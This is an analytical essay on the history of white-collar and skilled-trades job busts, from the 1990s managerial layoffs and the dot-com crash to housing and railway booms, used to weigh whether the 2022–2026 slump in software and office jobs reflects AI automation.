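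The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1995) also found that 3.8 percent of long-serving workers lost their jobs in 1991 and 1992. That was about the same share as ten years earlier, in a far worse recession, but more of the losses were in white-collar and service work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1997) found that white-collar workers lost jobs at the same rate as workers overall, and blue-collar workers at a higher rate. *The Incidence and Costs of Job Loss* (Farber, 1993) found that job security had clearly worsened for men aged 40 to 60 with a degree, who had been especially safe. Of these men, 5 percent lost a job in 1990 or 1991, compared with 3.9 percent in 1982 or 1983. Job loss was still concentrated among the young and the less educated.

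The phrase "white-collar recession" was an exaggeration, but it had some basis. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *White-and-blue-collar jobs in the recent recession and recovery* (1992) found that blue-collar workers suffered most in the recession, but that white-collar employment was growing unusually slowly by historical standards. The phrase may also reflect that people who wrote about the economy knew more office workers. Surveys of job loss understate the harm because they leave out people who failed to get hired.

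Farber found that job losses workers attributed to slack work rose and fell with the economy, but losses they attributed to abolished positions did not. Among managers, losses from abolished positions rose from 1.3 percent in 1987–89 to 3 percent in 1991–93. That was about half of the total rise in managers' job loss, and slack work accounted for nearly all the rest. Among all college graduates, losses from abolished positions were still rising in 1993–95. Workers who lost a job this way and found another full-time one took a larger pay cut than those whose plant had closed.

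Farber saw two possible explanations for the managers' figures. If companies had permanently loosened their ties with their staff, job loss would stay high. If they were making a one-time adjustment, for example because information technology let fewer managers do the same work, job loss would rise for a few years and then fall back. It fell back in 1993 to 1995, which Farber took as preliminary evidence for the one-time adjustment.

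That possibility complicates the distinction between a cycle and automation. If computers did replace some managers in the early 1990s, layoffs would still have peaked and subsided much as they do in an ordinary downturn. The permanent change would have appeared only in the number of managers.

The evidence has a serious gap because, from 1994, the survey's interviewers did not ask people who had lost a job for some "other" reason about their occupation. A growing number of people gave this answer. By 1993 to 1995 "other" was the largest category, and it accounted for nearly all the rise in the overall rate of job loss over the preceding decade. Farber could only guess at what it contained, with possibilities including misreported resignations and early retirements.

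Because the recession touched so many kinds of office work, students had no obvious subject to abandon. Computer science is a poor guide to their mood because its numbers had already collapsed in the 1980s for an unrelated reason. Departments without enough teachers turned away students who still wanted to enrol, according to Stanford University's *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?*

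Unemployment kept rising during what economists came to call a jobless recovery, and peaked at 7.4 percent in 1992. It had fallen to 5.6 percent by 1995, but a larger share of Americans lost a job in the three years to 1995 than in the recession of the early 1980s.

### The dot-com crash

The third bust began on the stock market. Investors put large sums into internet companies in the late 1990s, and the NASDAQ index, which contains many technology shares, rose from 740 at the start of 1995 to 5,132 in March 2000. It had fallen to 1,108 by October 2002. Start-ups closed and large companies cut staff. *Job Loss in the United States, 1981-2001* (Farber, 2003) found that it was much harder for people who lost jobs in the 2001 recession to get new ones.

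In *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?*, Stanford computer scientist Eric Roberts reports that total employment in information technology dipped only slightly between 2000 and 2002 and soon passed its earlier level. By 2004 the industry was hiring at the pre-crash rate, and by 2005 new computing graduates had considerably better prospects than graduates in any other subject.

The labour market recovered in about four years, but the supply of graduates took roughly twice as long to start growing again. eWEEK (2008) reported that the share of new undergraduates who planned to major in computer science fell by 70 percent between 2000 and 2005. At Stanford, in Silicon Valley, only 87 students were majoring in the subject in 2007–08, compared with 353 nine years later, according to IEEE-USA InSight. *A History of Capacity Challenges in Computer Science* (Roberts, 2016) shows that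 the number of degrees awarded nationally peaked in 2005 and started to rise again in 2009.

Roberts blames a widespread belief that computing jobs would soon be automated or moved to countries with lower wages. When Maria Klawe, then Princeton's dean of engineering, said in a talk that career opportunities in the field were at an all-time high, online comments ran at least ten to one against her. Yet the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, reported in 2006 that the United States had more information-technology jobs than at the height of the boom, despite a significant increase in offshoring.

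Roberts was arguing for more support for a subject he taught, and he concedes that memories of the crash also kept students away. Share prices may be a simpler explanation for some of the delay. EdSurge's *Computer Science Degrees and Technology's Boom-and-Bust Cycle* (2018) reports that Mehran Sahami, a colleague of Roberts at Stanford, found that the number of students choosing computer science there had closely followed the NASDAQ, with both peaking in 2000. In 2005 the index was still at less than half its peak, so students who were guided by share prices would have stayed away even if they had never heard of offshoring.

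But Roberts's claim about the jobs is well supported. The class of 2005 found work easily even though it was the largest of that cycle, so a shortage of competitors cannot explain its success.

### What became of the offshoring forecasts

The offshoring forecasts that frightened students came from credible sources. Forrester, a market research firm, predicted in 2002 that 3.3 million American service jobs would move abroad by 2015. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, estimated in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007) that between 22 and 29 percent of American jobs could be done from abroad within a decade or two. He scored each occupation by how easily its work could be delivered electronically, and computer programmers scored highest.

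Forrester predicted how many jobs would move abroad, whereas Blinder estimated how many could, without predicting that all of them would. Blinder's estimate is similar to an AI exposure score, which estimates which tasks a model could speed up. No official series counts the jobs that companies have moved abroad, so nobody can check Forrester's number directly. The prediction that most people took from such studies, that programming had no future in rich countries, is easier to judge.

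It was close to correct about the occupation that official statisticians call "computer programmer", which shrank in the United States from more than 500,000 people in 2000 to fewer than 150,000 in 2023. But it was bad career advice, because over the same period the number of software developers, whom statisticians at first called software engineers, grew from roughly 640,000 to more than 1.6 million. Together, the two occupations grew by about half.

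Officially, developers design software, while programmers mainly write and test code to someone else's design. Some of the shift is surely relabelling, as employers gave the grander title of developer to people whose work hardly changed. But some of it is real, because companies could buy packaged software instead of writing their own, send routine coding to India, and use better tools that let one person both design and write a program. Most of the decline came before AI models could write useful code.

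An exchange from 2008 shows how both sides could be right. Stephen Andriole, a professor at Villanova University, wrote that programming jobs would decline, become more specialised and spread around the world, and that large American companies already employed far fewer programmers than before. Roberts replied that Andriole was looking at only one sector, and that jobs in the industry as a whole would keep growing. The number of programmers fell while the industry grew. Blinder had also identified a vulnerable occupation, but his ranking didn't show what would happen to the people who might have entered it.

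### Alarm, boom and bust

*Falling Behind?* (2014), by the demographer Michael Teitelbaum, places the engineering and computing busts in a series of five rounds of "alarm, boom and bust" in American science and engineering since the Second World War. Each round lasted about 10 to 15 years. A round starts when employers, universities or officials warn of a dangerous shortage of scientists and engineers. The government responds with research money, support for students or more visas, and the supply grows. Then funding or demand drops, and the people who trained in response to the alarm graduate into a poor job market. Their difficulties discourage the next group of students, which helps bring about another alarm.

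Warnings of shortages of technical workers have often been badly timed. In 1989 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Time to Worry About Technical Manpower* described the country's technical workforce as in deep trouble, a year before a recession and as the Cold War was ending. The Computing Research Association published its study of the shortage of information-technology workers in 1999. The National Academies gathered evidence for a similar study during the boom but released it in 2001, after the shortage had ended.

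Forecasts of a glut have been no more accurate. Around 1950 the Department of Labor predicted a surplus of engineers. According to LeBold and Sheridan, first-year engineering enrolment had already fallen from 93,000 in 1946, when veterans were crowding into the universities, and it reached 34,299 in 1950. The next decade was a boom time for engineers.

Teitelbaum's sequence fits fields that depend heavily on public money, such as aerospace, better than it fits office work in general. Nobody had been warning of a shortage of middle managers before 1990. The sequence also doesn't explain why demand falls. The cause was a political decision in 1970 and a collapse in share prices in 2000. In each round, people mistook temporary conditions for permanent ones, in good times and bad.

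### A change that did not reverse

The history so far suggests that these busts were cyclical, since each one ended and the profession grew again. Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) identify an important exception. In *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, they argue that American employers' demand for cognitive work, the work of managers, professionals and technicians, grew for decades and then began to fall around 2000. The dot-com crash came at the same time, but they say demand stayed weak long after technology companies had recovered.

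Highly skilled workers who could not find cognitive work took jobs that less educated people would otherwise have had, pushing those people into worse jobs or out of work. This had begun before the financial crisis of 2008, which made it more obvious. Because graduates were taking less skilled jobs, their unemployment rate could stay fairly low while demand for the work they had trained for was falling. The unemployment rate similarly understated the trouble among engineers in 1971.

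Beaudry and colleagues treat cognitive workers partly as builders, who design and install the systems through which companies use information technology. Companies needed many such workers while building those systems, but fewer to maintain and improve them afterwards. Electricians lose work in the same way when a region stops adding data centres. On this explanation, a boom in demand for skill can end because the new technology has been installed successfully, even if machines have not taken over cognitive work.

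The theory is harder to establish than the slowdown itself, because trade with China, weak investment and the growing number of graduates also affected the labour market after 2000. Cognitive work as a whole can slow down while one part of it grows rapidly, so Roberts can be right about software. But the period after 2000 is evidence against the idea that white-collar hiring always returns to its old path.

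### How far the comparison with AI goes

The earlier busts show that a slump that hits professionals unusually hard is not in itself a sign of automation. In one of them, professionals' unemployment rate rose in two years from about a third of the national rate to more than half of it, mainly because of federal budgets and a large supply of graduates. Popular explanations also deserve suspicion. Americans were about right in 1970 and exaggerated in 1990, and after 2000 they still believed computing jobs were dying out years after hiring had recovered.

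The Stanford Review's *The Class of 2026 is struggling to find jobs*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, argues that AI, like offshoring before it, is a convenient scapegoat for an entry-level slump that will end when interest rates fall. It cites Roberts in support, but his history of the crash does not attribute the recovery to lower rates. More fundamentally, Roberts could answer the pessimists of 2005 with figures showing that companies were hiring again and new graduates were finding jobs, while optimists in 2026 do not yet have such figures for software.

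The length of the present slump also counts against a close parallel with the dot-com bust. Hiring in computing returned to its old rate about four years after the NASDAQ peaked. In May 2026, four years after software vacancies peaked, they were still more than a quarter below their February 2020 level. Vacancies and hires are different measures, and Boeing's two decades show that a cyclical fall can last a very long time for one employer. But if this slump were following the dot-com timetable, we would expect a fuller recovery by now.

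Offshoring is also an imperfect guide to how AI might affect an occupation. Foreign programmers took years to train, worked in other time zones and needed someone in the United States to specify and check their work, and their wages rose as demand for them grew. Those limits helped to protect US software developers while the number of US programmers fell. AI shares some of the limits, especially the need for someone to decide what to build and check that it works, but not the others, because a company can run more copies of a model without training anyone. How much protection remains depends on whether models become able to specify and check the work too, and we can't learn that from busts before 2022.

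## Have the skilled trades had booms and busts of their own?

American construction lost almost three in ten of its jobs between 2006 and 2011, a far larger share than computing lost after the dot-com crash. Construction is a rough proxy for the skilled trades. It employs more electricians and plumbers than any other industry, and its employment figures go back a long way, but building firms also employ labourers and office staff, and many welders and electricians work in factories.

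### The housing boom and bust

U.S. construction employment rose from about 4.6 million at its low point in the early 1990s to 7.7 million in 2006, according to Kirchhoff's *The Construction Sector in the U.S. Economy* (2011). Low interest rates and the housing boom accounted for much of the later growth. Construction spending reached nearly 9 percent of the country's economic output in 2006, then fell to about 5 percent by 2010.

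Construction employment peaked at 7,726,000 in April 2006. By January 2011 it had fallen 29 percent to 5,455,000, the lowest since March 1996, according to ForConstructionPros' *January Construction Employment Falls for 5th Month in a Row*. The industry had lost no more than 18 percent of its jobs in any of the three earlier downturns since 1960, Construction Dive reports.

Unemployment among construction workers reached 27.1 percent in February 2010. Building slows every winter, which exaggerates that figure, but the rate was still 18.8 percent the following November, according to Building Design+Construction's *Construction unemployment rate jumps 18.8% between October and November*. Total construction employment did not pass its 2006 peak until 2022. House-building fared worst, losing 43 percent of its jobs between mid-2006 and early 2011, according to ConstructConnect figures. After years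 of recovery, its employment was still 19 percent below its peak.

Not everyone in the trades lost work at the same time. The table shows Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the yearly change in jobs at specialty trade contractors, which do wiring, plumbing, roofing and similar work.

| Year | Trade contractors, housing | Trade contractors, other buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | +199,300 | +71,800 |
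| 2006 | −56,200 | +152,100 |
| 2007 | −178,200 | +36,300 |
| 2008 | −351,000 | −149,500 |
| 2009 | −292,100 | −379,500 |
| 2010 | −91,700 | −59,700 |
| 2011 | +34,100 | +56,700 |

In 2006 and 2007, contractors working on offices, hospitals and other non-residential buildings added 188,000 jobs, while those working on housing lost 234,000. An electrician who had wired new houses could often find other building work for the first two years of the bust. That stopped in 2008, and in 2009 non-residential contractors cut more jobs than residential contractors.

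The housing boom also produced no lasting job gains at residential trade contractors. Their employment rose 29.7 percent between 2001 and 2006, then fell 32 percent by 2009, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The impact of the U.S. housing bubble and bust on employment, 2001–09* (2011). Together, those changes left employment about 12 percent below its 2001 level.

### Trainees and people who left

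Beginners seem to have suffered more than qualified workers. Between May 2006 and May 2010, employment fell in 40 of the 46 construction occupations, and in some it halved, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction employment*. Losses were often steepest among helpers, who carry materials and assist qualified tradespeople and are the closest group to trainees in those figures. The number of registered apprentices nationally, many of them in construction, also fell in the years after 2008, as contractors ran short of work.

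Many of the men who lost construction jobs did not move to another industry. Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo (2016), in *The Masking of the Decline in Manufacturing Employment by the Housing Bubble*, studied American men aged 25 to 54 without a four-year degree. The share of these men working in construction or manufacturing fell from about 30 percent in 2008 to 23 percent in 2014, and the share with no job rose by nearly as much. These group totals can't show what happened to individual men, but if most of the men had found work in shops or warehouses, the share without jobs would not have risen so much.

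### Young people who skipped college

Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo also studied how the boom affected education. A housing boom raises the earnings that an 18-year-old gives up by enrolling in college. Their 2018 paper, *Housing Booms and Busts, Labor Market Opportunities, and College Attendance*, compared American cities that had large housing booms with cities that had small ones.

A simple comparison of this kind could mislead, because a thriving city may have both expensive houses and plenty of jobs for reasons unrelated to housing. Charles and colleagues therefore used sudden breaks in the trend of local house prices. A city's population or industries usually change gradually, so an abrupt jump in prices is more likely to come from speculation.

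Larger housing booms reduced college enrolment among both men and women, mostly at two-year colleges. According to Chicago Booth's *How the Housing Boom Led to a Bust in College Attendance*, people born in 1979, who turned 18 as the boom was starting, had the lowest rates of attendance and were much more likely to be working by age 20.

Charles and colleagues found in their 2015 working paper that the bust generally undid the boom's gains in jobs and pay. Enrolment mostly recovered during the bust, but that helped younger students, and those who had been of college age during the boom remained less educated than they would otherwise have been. The working paper attributed about 30 percent of the slowdown in the growth of college attainment to the boom, and the published version about 25 percent.

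In the cobweb model, high pay draws people into training for the occupation that offers it, but here it drew people out of training because much of the work required little. The finding is therefore a stronger reason for caution about labouring on a building site than about entering a licensed trade. Someone who completed an electrician's apprenticeship in 2006 may have lost their job in 2009, but they still had the qualification when building recovered.

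### How the housing boom hid the loss of factory jobs

The United States lost about a third of its manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2015. During the housing boom, from 2000 to 2006, construction added jobs about as fast as manufacturing lost them, so the combined number of jobs in the two sectors hardly changed. That number fell sharply when construction collapsed.

Two national trends can coincide by accident, so Charles and colleagues compared 275 metropolitan areas. Some had lost many factory jobs, some had had a large housing boom, and some had had both. For each area they measured two changes between 2000 and 2006. M is the change in the percentage of men aged 25 to 54 without a degree who worked in manufacturing. H is the change in housing demand, calculated as the sum of the log changes in house prices and building permits. A city where prices rose by 50% and permits by 25% would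 have an H of about 0.63. The average H was 0.66.

They then estimated how the two changes affected E, the change in the percentage of these men who had any job. Leaving out a constant and adjustments for each area's population, education and share of women in the workforce, the result for 2000 to 2006 was:

E = (0.47 × M) + (2.3 × H)

In the average area, M was −2.6, so the loss of factory work reduced men's employment by about 1.2 percentage points. The housing boom raised it by about 1.5 points, enough to cancel the loss. About four-fifths of the housing effect came from jobs in construction itself.

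When E covers the years to 2012, with M and H still measured over the boom, the coefficient on M rises to 0.65 and the coefficient on H falls to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

| Effect on men's employment in the average area | By 2006 | By 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of factory jobs, 2000–06 | −1.2 points | −1.7 points |
| Housing boom, 2000–06 | +1.5 points | +0.3 points, possibly zero |

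Factory closures also make people poorer and so reduce demand for houses, which could make the two causes hard to separate. Charles and colleagues got similar results from a more complicated model that allowed for this, and from one that used the sudden breaks in house prices. Comparing cities still can't detect anything that affected them all equally, such as a change in national interest rates, so it is better for showing that the two effects offset each other than for measuring the national total. In their longer paper, *Housing Booms, Manufacturing Decline, and Labor Market Outcomes*, Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo nevertheless estimate that roughly 40 percent of the fall in employment in the 2000s came from manufacturing decline.

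Some former factory workers moved into construction during the boom. In a survey of 2,161 men who had lost factory jobs between the early 1990s and 2005, about 69 percent had found new work. Those who lost their jobs during the boom, in areas where it was especially large, were about 9 percentage points more likely to have found work, and construction jobs accounted for around half of that difference. They were better off for a few years, but many presumably lost their jobs again when the building stopped.

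The study is relevant here because a temporary construction boom hid a lasting decline in manufacturing. An economist who looked only at total employment would have seen a healthy labour market for men without degrees in 2006 and a terrible recession in 2010, and might then have expected the jobs to return with the recovery. In both years, the economist would have missed a structural decline that had been under way for a decade.

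Data centre construction could now be masking a loss of office jobs, as housebuilding once masked the loss of factory jobs. If so, total national employment would look steady until construction slowed. The lost office jobs would then show up alongside the lost construction jobs, as if the same recession had caused both.

The parallel is weaker for individuals. A laid-off machinist could start work on a building site within weeks, but a laid-off marketing analyst would need years of training to become an electrician. A boom in the trades could therefore steady the national employment figures while doing little for office workers. Even in the 2000s, much of the gain went to different people from those who had lost out. The decline of manufacturing mainly hurt older men without degrees, whereas the housing boom helped younger people and immigrants most. Healthy total employment could therefore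 hide a structural decline in office work, so testing for one requires data on office jobs specifically.

### British railways in the 1840s

Demand for data centres, unlike demand for houses, comes from a new technology. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s is probably the best-documented earlier boom of this kind. According to Odlyzko (2012), *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new line when the country had about 2,000, and the companies had built roughly half of the new line by the early 1850s. At the peak in 1847, railway investment was about three-quarters the size of the national budget, and the workforce building the railways was about twice the size of the British Army.

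Parliament and the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railways, counted the people building lines separately from those running them. The 1847 figures below come from a parliamentary return that Odlyzko cites, and the rest come from the department's *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade* for 1858.

| Date | Building railways | Running railways | Total |
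|---|---|---|---|
| May 1847 | 256,509 | 47,218 | 303,727 |
| May 1848 | 188,177 | 52,688 | 240,865 |
| June 1850 | 58,884 | 60,325 | 119,209 |
| June 1852 | 35,935 | 67,601 | 103,536 |
| June 1856 | 36,473 | 102,117 | 138,590 |

The number of people building railways fell by 86 percent in five years, even though the network kept growing. This is broadly consistent with the accelerator principle. In 1848, each mile under construction employed about 64 people, and each mile open to traffic employed about 12.

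The operating jobs lasted, and their number grew every year to 1856, but far too slowly to replace the construction jobs. By 1852 the railways had added about 20,000 operating jobs and lost 220,000 construction jobs. Permanent employment reached 275,000 by 1873 (richardjohnbr, 2008, *Railways*), so it took about a quarter of a century for running the railways to employ as many people as building them had at the peak.

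Railway shares peaked in mid-1845 and then fell fairly steadily for four years, but investment kept rising until 1847 because companies were still building the lines that Parliament had approved. Construction workers can be in great demand well after investors start to lose confidence, so a shortage of electricians is poor evidence that a boom will last for years more.

Brooke (1989), in *The Railway Navvy*, estimates that masons, carpenters, blacksmiths and other skilled workers usually made up only 10 to 20 percent of the workforce that built the railways. The rest were labourers, known as navvies. A minority travelled from contract to contract, but most were local men, largely farm workers, who could earn a fifth to a half more on the railway than on the land. Brooke assumes that most went back to farm work when the railway work ended, though the surviving records do not show where they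 went. Leaving railway work was probably easier for a farm labourer who had spent a year digging cuttings than leaving the trade would be for an electrician who had spent five years qualifying, although the electrician has more kinds of work to go to.

### The fibre boom of 1996 to 2001

In 1996 the United States opened its telephone markets to more competition, and over the next five years companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable across the country. Internet traffic was roughly doubling each year, but executives at WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, told audiences that it was doubling every 100 days, or growing about twelvefold a year. The actual growth was not enough to fill all the cable the companies were laying, and many of them went bankrupt, including WorldCom in 2002.

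Telecommunications companies employed about 1.4 million Americans in 2001, about 1.1 million in 2004 and fewer than 900,000 by 2012, even though traffic on the new cables kept growing enormously. These totals cover the companies' own technicians, clerks and sales staff but leave out most of the contractors' crews who dug the trenches, so they separate building from operating less cleanly than the British railway figures do. They still show that the jobs that might have lasted after construction declined too.

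Railways needed more drivers, porters and signalmen as they carried more passengers, but a fibre network can carry far more data with hardly any extra staff once engineers have replaced the equipment at each end. Mobile phones and automated switching also removed many jobs on the older telephone network. Whether a building boom leaves lasting work therefore depends on how many people it takes to run what was built, and a technology can succeed and still leave few jobs. For trade workers, the prospect of permanent work in data centres depends on how many technicians a finished one employs.

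### Do office work and the trades decline together?

The last three American recessions before the pandemic give three different answers.

| Downturn | Office and professional work | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | Managers losing a job within three years rose from 6.4 to 9.3 percent | Employment fell by about 13 percent |
| 2001 | Severe bust, concentrated in technology | Employment fell by 3 percent in two years, then boomed |
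| 2007–09 | Unemployment among graduates rose from about 2 to nearly 5 percent | Employment fell by 29 percent between 2006 and 2011 |

White-collar work and the skilled trades both declined in 1990, and construction employment fell from about 5.3 million to 4.6 million. Both declined again in 2007 to 2009, but the trades suffered far more because the recession had started in housing. Construction took sixteen years to recover, whereas graduates had a few bad years.

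Only 2001 shows a clear split. While technology companies were cutting staff, construction lost just 207,000 jobs between March 2001 and March 2003 and then entered the largest boom in its history. But this was not a general split between office and manual work, because tradespeople in factories were also doing very badly.

A general recession therefore tends to reduce demand for both white-collar and skilled-trades workers. Demand for the two groups diverges when a downturn starts in an industry that employs mostly one of them. Some office jobs also follow the building cycle. The number of parliamentary agents, who steered railway bills through Parliament, rose from 27 in 1841 to 141 in 1851, then fell to 70 by 1861.

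In the years after 2001, as now, programmers were in trouble and builders were in demand. The Federal Reserve responded to the 2001 recession by cutting interest rates from 6.5 percent to 1 percent in two and a half years, and cheap mortgages helped set off the housing boom. From March 2022 the Fed raised rates instead, so cheap borrowing cannot explain the strong demand for electricians since then.

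## What has happened to software and office jobs since 2020?

In early 2022 American employers were advertising more than twice as many software jobs as in February 2020, just before the pandemic. By the end of 2023 they were advertising fewer than before the pandemic, and the number has since recovered only part of the way to its pre-pandemic level. Total employment in the sectors with the most office jobs changed far less. It grew until late 2022 or early 2023 and has fallen by about 2 percent since.

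### Software vacancies and hires

Hiring of software engineers rose and fell along with vacancies. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, reports that American companies hired 239,000 software engineers a year at the peak in 2022, and that the number fell every year after that, to 113,000 in the twelve months to April 2026. Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter about technology careers, took these figures from Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes among 124 million professionals. Hires can halve while the number of engineers employed barely changes, because companies have fewer posts to refill when engineers stay where they are.

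The table follows Indeed's index of software vacancies, using readings from FRED, Fortune (2025) and Indeed Hiring Lab.

| Date | Software vacancies (February 2020 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2025 | 66 |
| July 2025 | 64 |
| 5 December 2025 | 67 |
| 1 May 2026 | 72 |
| June 2026 | about 73 |

Much of the fall since 2022 only reversed the earlier surge, but the further drop to about a third below the pre-pandemic level still needs explaining. Other kinds of work did not follow the same pattern. In June 2026, vacancies of all kinds stood at 101 on the same scale, manufacturing at about 115, health care at about 112, and human resources, another office occupation, at about 93.

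### A partial recovery

Indeed Hiring Lab reported in July 2026 that software vacancies had grown by almost 15 percent since 24 February 2025, while vacancies overall had fallen by 7 percent. Software vacancies were still about 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, so the rebound had closed roughly a quarter of the gap.

The researchers chose that starting date because Anthropic released Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, on that day. The index was also near its low point then. Measured from 7 February, when the index was 66 on FRED, the rise is closer to 10 percent. Demand has recovered on either measure, and it has recovered in other countries too. Software developers' share of vacancies has been rising in most of the large rich economies that Indeed Hiring Lab examined, though not in France or Germany.

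Vacancies in other office occupations also fell and then began to recover. Between May 2022 and May 2026, they generally fell most in the occupations with the highest AI exposure, but from May 2025 the same occupations generally recovered most. This pattern does not fit a steady decline in demand for exposed work, although some rebound is to be expected in the occupations that fell furthest.

Beginners are still competing for a small share of software vacancies, but the past year's rebound does not seem to have made that share much smaller. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase, but software advertisements were mostly for senior staff anyway. In a separate analysis, Indeed Hiring Lab put the senior share at 69.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 14 percent for all occupations. If both analyses define "senior" in the same way, senior and other software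 vacancies grew at about the same rate over the year. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent of the increase, which is a more distinctive feature of the rebound.

Newer figures suggest the recovery may have stalled. Rachitsky also uses data from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Engineering openings at these companies grew 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, but only 2.5 percent in the year to November 2026. There were fewer in November than in March. Openings for product managers, who decide what software should do, were up 75 percent from their low in March 2023, while demand for designers was at a record low.

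TrueUp's and Indeed's data differ on when the recovery started. TrueUp's count of openings at technology companies was growing quickly in 2024, a year before Indeed's software index began to rise. Both could be right, because TrueUp leaves out banks, retailers and other employers of developers, and Indeed's index leaves out jobs outside the United States. Technology companies may have started looking for engineers before other employers did, or they may have been looking in other countries.

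It is also unclear how many of the advertised jobs are filled. Since January 2024, engineering openings worldwide have risen by 44 percent, while hires of engineers in the United States have fallen by 17 percent. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to recruit. That would be surprising when so many engineers are looking for work, unless companies have become much more selective. Some of the difference must come from comparing worldwide figures with American ones, and some may come from advertisements that employers are in no hurry to fill. Hires are the better guide to an engineer's chances of finding a job, and they had not recovered by April 2026.

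Openings for technology recruiters have risen by nearly 300 percent since mid-2023, which is a hopeful sign because companies usually take on recruiters when they plan to hire. But Rachitsky also finds that the technology job market is now growing mostly outside software, so many of those recruiters may be hiring for other roles.

### The missing office jobs

Figures for office work as a whole are less dramatic but cover many more people. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, calls finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services the white-collar core of the economy. These sectors had about 34 million jobs in mid-2026, 22 percent of the American total, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). They added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade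 to April 2023 and have lost an average of 19,000 a month since. Employment in all other sectors grew by 3.7 percent over the same three years.

The decline was hard to see at first. In June 2023, two months after employment appears to have peaked, *Are White-Collar Jobs Disappearing?* (Maurer, 2023) reported experts' view that talk of the end of professional jobs was overblown. The date of the peak is uncertain. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) puts it in November 2022 rather than April 2023. Employment was nearly flat between those months, so a small data revision or a slightly different list of industries could move the peak from one to the other.

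The same article estimates that these sectors employ 2.3 million fewer people than they would have if the growth of the 2010s had continued. They added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019. At that rate they would have gained about 3.4 million jobs in the six years to early 2026, so a gap of 2.3 million implies that they gained about 1.1 million. The sectors therefore still employ more people than before the pandemic, and the gap consists mostly of jobs that were never created.

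The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend used. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* takes the 1.9 percent annual employment growth in these sectors from 2015 to 2019 and extends it from December 2019. Because this rate is higher and the growth compounds, the gap is about 3 million jobs. The table below applies both trends, and two slower ones for comparison, to a starting level of about 33 million jobs at the end of 2019.

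| Assumed growth after 2019 | Expected gain in six years | Gap in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 percent a year (Levanon) | 4.0 million | about 3 million |
| 569,000 jobs a year (Axios) | 3.4 million | 2.3 million |
| 1 percent a year | 2.0 million | about 1 million |
| 0.5 percent a year | 1.0 million | none |

Levanon argues that growth was so steady from 2015 to 2019, in several different industries, that it probably reflects the sectors' underlying rate. But unemployment was falling throughout those years as people who had lost work after 2007 found jobs, and employment can't keep growing at that pace once most people who want a job have one. However, a lack of available workers cannot explain why office sectors shrank while the rest of the economy grew. If office sectors had kept up with other sectors since April 2023, they would now have about 2 million more jobs. This estimate is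 not far from Axios's and does not use data from the 2010s.

Levanon's point that the gap is still widening adds little, because any rising trend will pull away from employment that is flat or falling. Professional and business services account for about 2 million of Levanon's 3 million missing jobs, and finance for 735,000. Information, the sector closest to technology, accounts for only 246,000, so trouble in the technology industry makes up less than a tenth of the shortfall. Employment in each of the three sectors is about 8 percent below trend.

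These figures count jobs by industry, though, rather than by occupation. Professional and business services include cleaners, security guards and agency temps who work in warehouses, so some of the missing jobs were probably not office jobs. An accountant at a hospital, meanwhile, counts as a health-care worker. Levanon presents the gap as a way to judge the effect of generative AI, but it reflects everything that has changed since 2019, including interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring surge.

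### Graduates and young technology workers

If companies are mainly leaving jobs unfilled, people looking for their first job should notice first. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks Americans aged 22 to 27 who have at least a bachelor's degree. It counts them as underemployed if they work in an occupation that does not usually require a degree. The most recent figures below come from *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), and those for early 2026 come from Quartz (2026).

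| Period | Unemployed (percent) | Underemployed (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 3.6 | – |
| July to September 2025 | 5.3 | – |
| October to December 2025 | 5.7 | 42.5 |
| January to March 2026 | 5.7 | 41.5 |
| July to September 2026 | 5.2 | 42.5 |

In 2019, when the national unemployment rate averaged 3.7 percent, recent graduates were about as likely to be unemployed as other workers. By the third quarter of 2026 their rate was 5.2 percent, which was about a percentage point above the national rate but their lowest in more than a year. Their position is clearly worse than before the pandemic, but it has not been deteriorating rapidly.

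Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US Current Population Survey to look for a sudden change in the summer of 2026, when a new class was entering the market and AI use at work had become widespread. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not searching made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. These results make a sudden collapse that summer unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a slow decline over several years, because the earlier summers would already include part of it.

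As with engineers in 1971, the unemployment rate alone may understate graduates' difficulties. The underemployment rate counts those who settled for jobs that did not need their degree. At the end of 2025 it reached its highest level since 2020, and it was back at that level in the third quarter of 2026 even though unemployment had fallen. Some of the fall in unemployment may therefore have come from graduates taking such jobs. Not all of these jobs are bad, and some lead to better ones later.

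Economists at Goldman Sachs found that unemployment among young technology workers has risen and is now higher than among technology workers as a whole (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Young people have higher unemployment in most occupations, so the rise is more informative than the gap.

### What counts of "AI layoffs" measure

Goldman Sachs also counts 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. The other widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It sorts announced job cuts by the reason the employer gave. Neither count involves checking whether AI could do the work or does it now.

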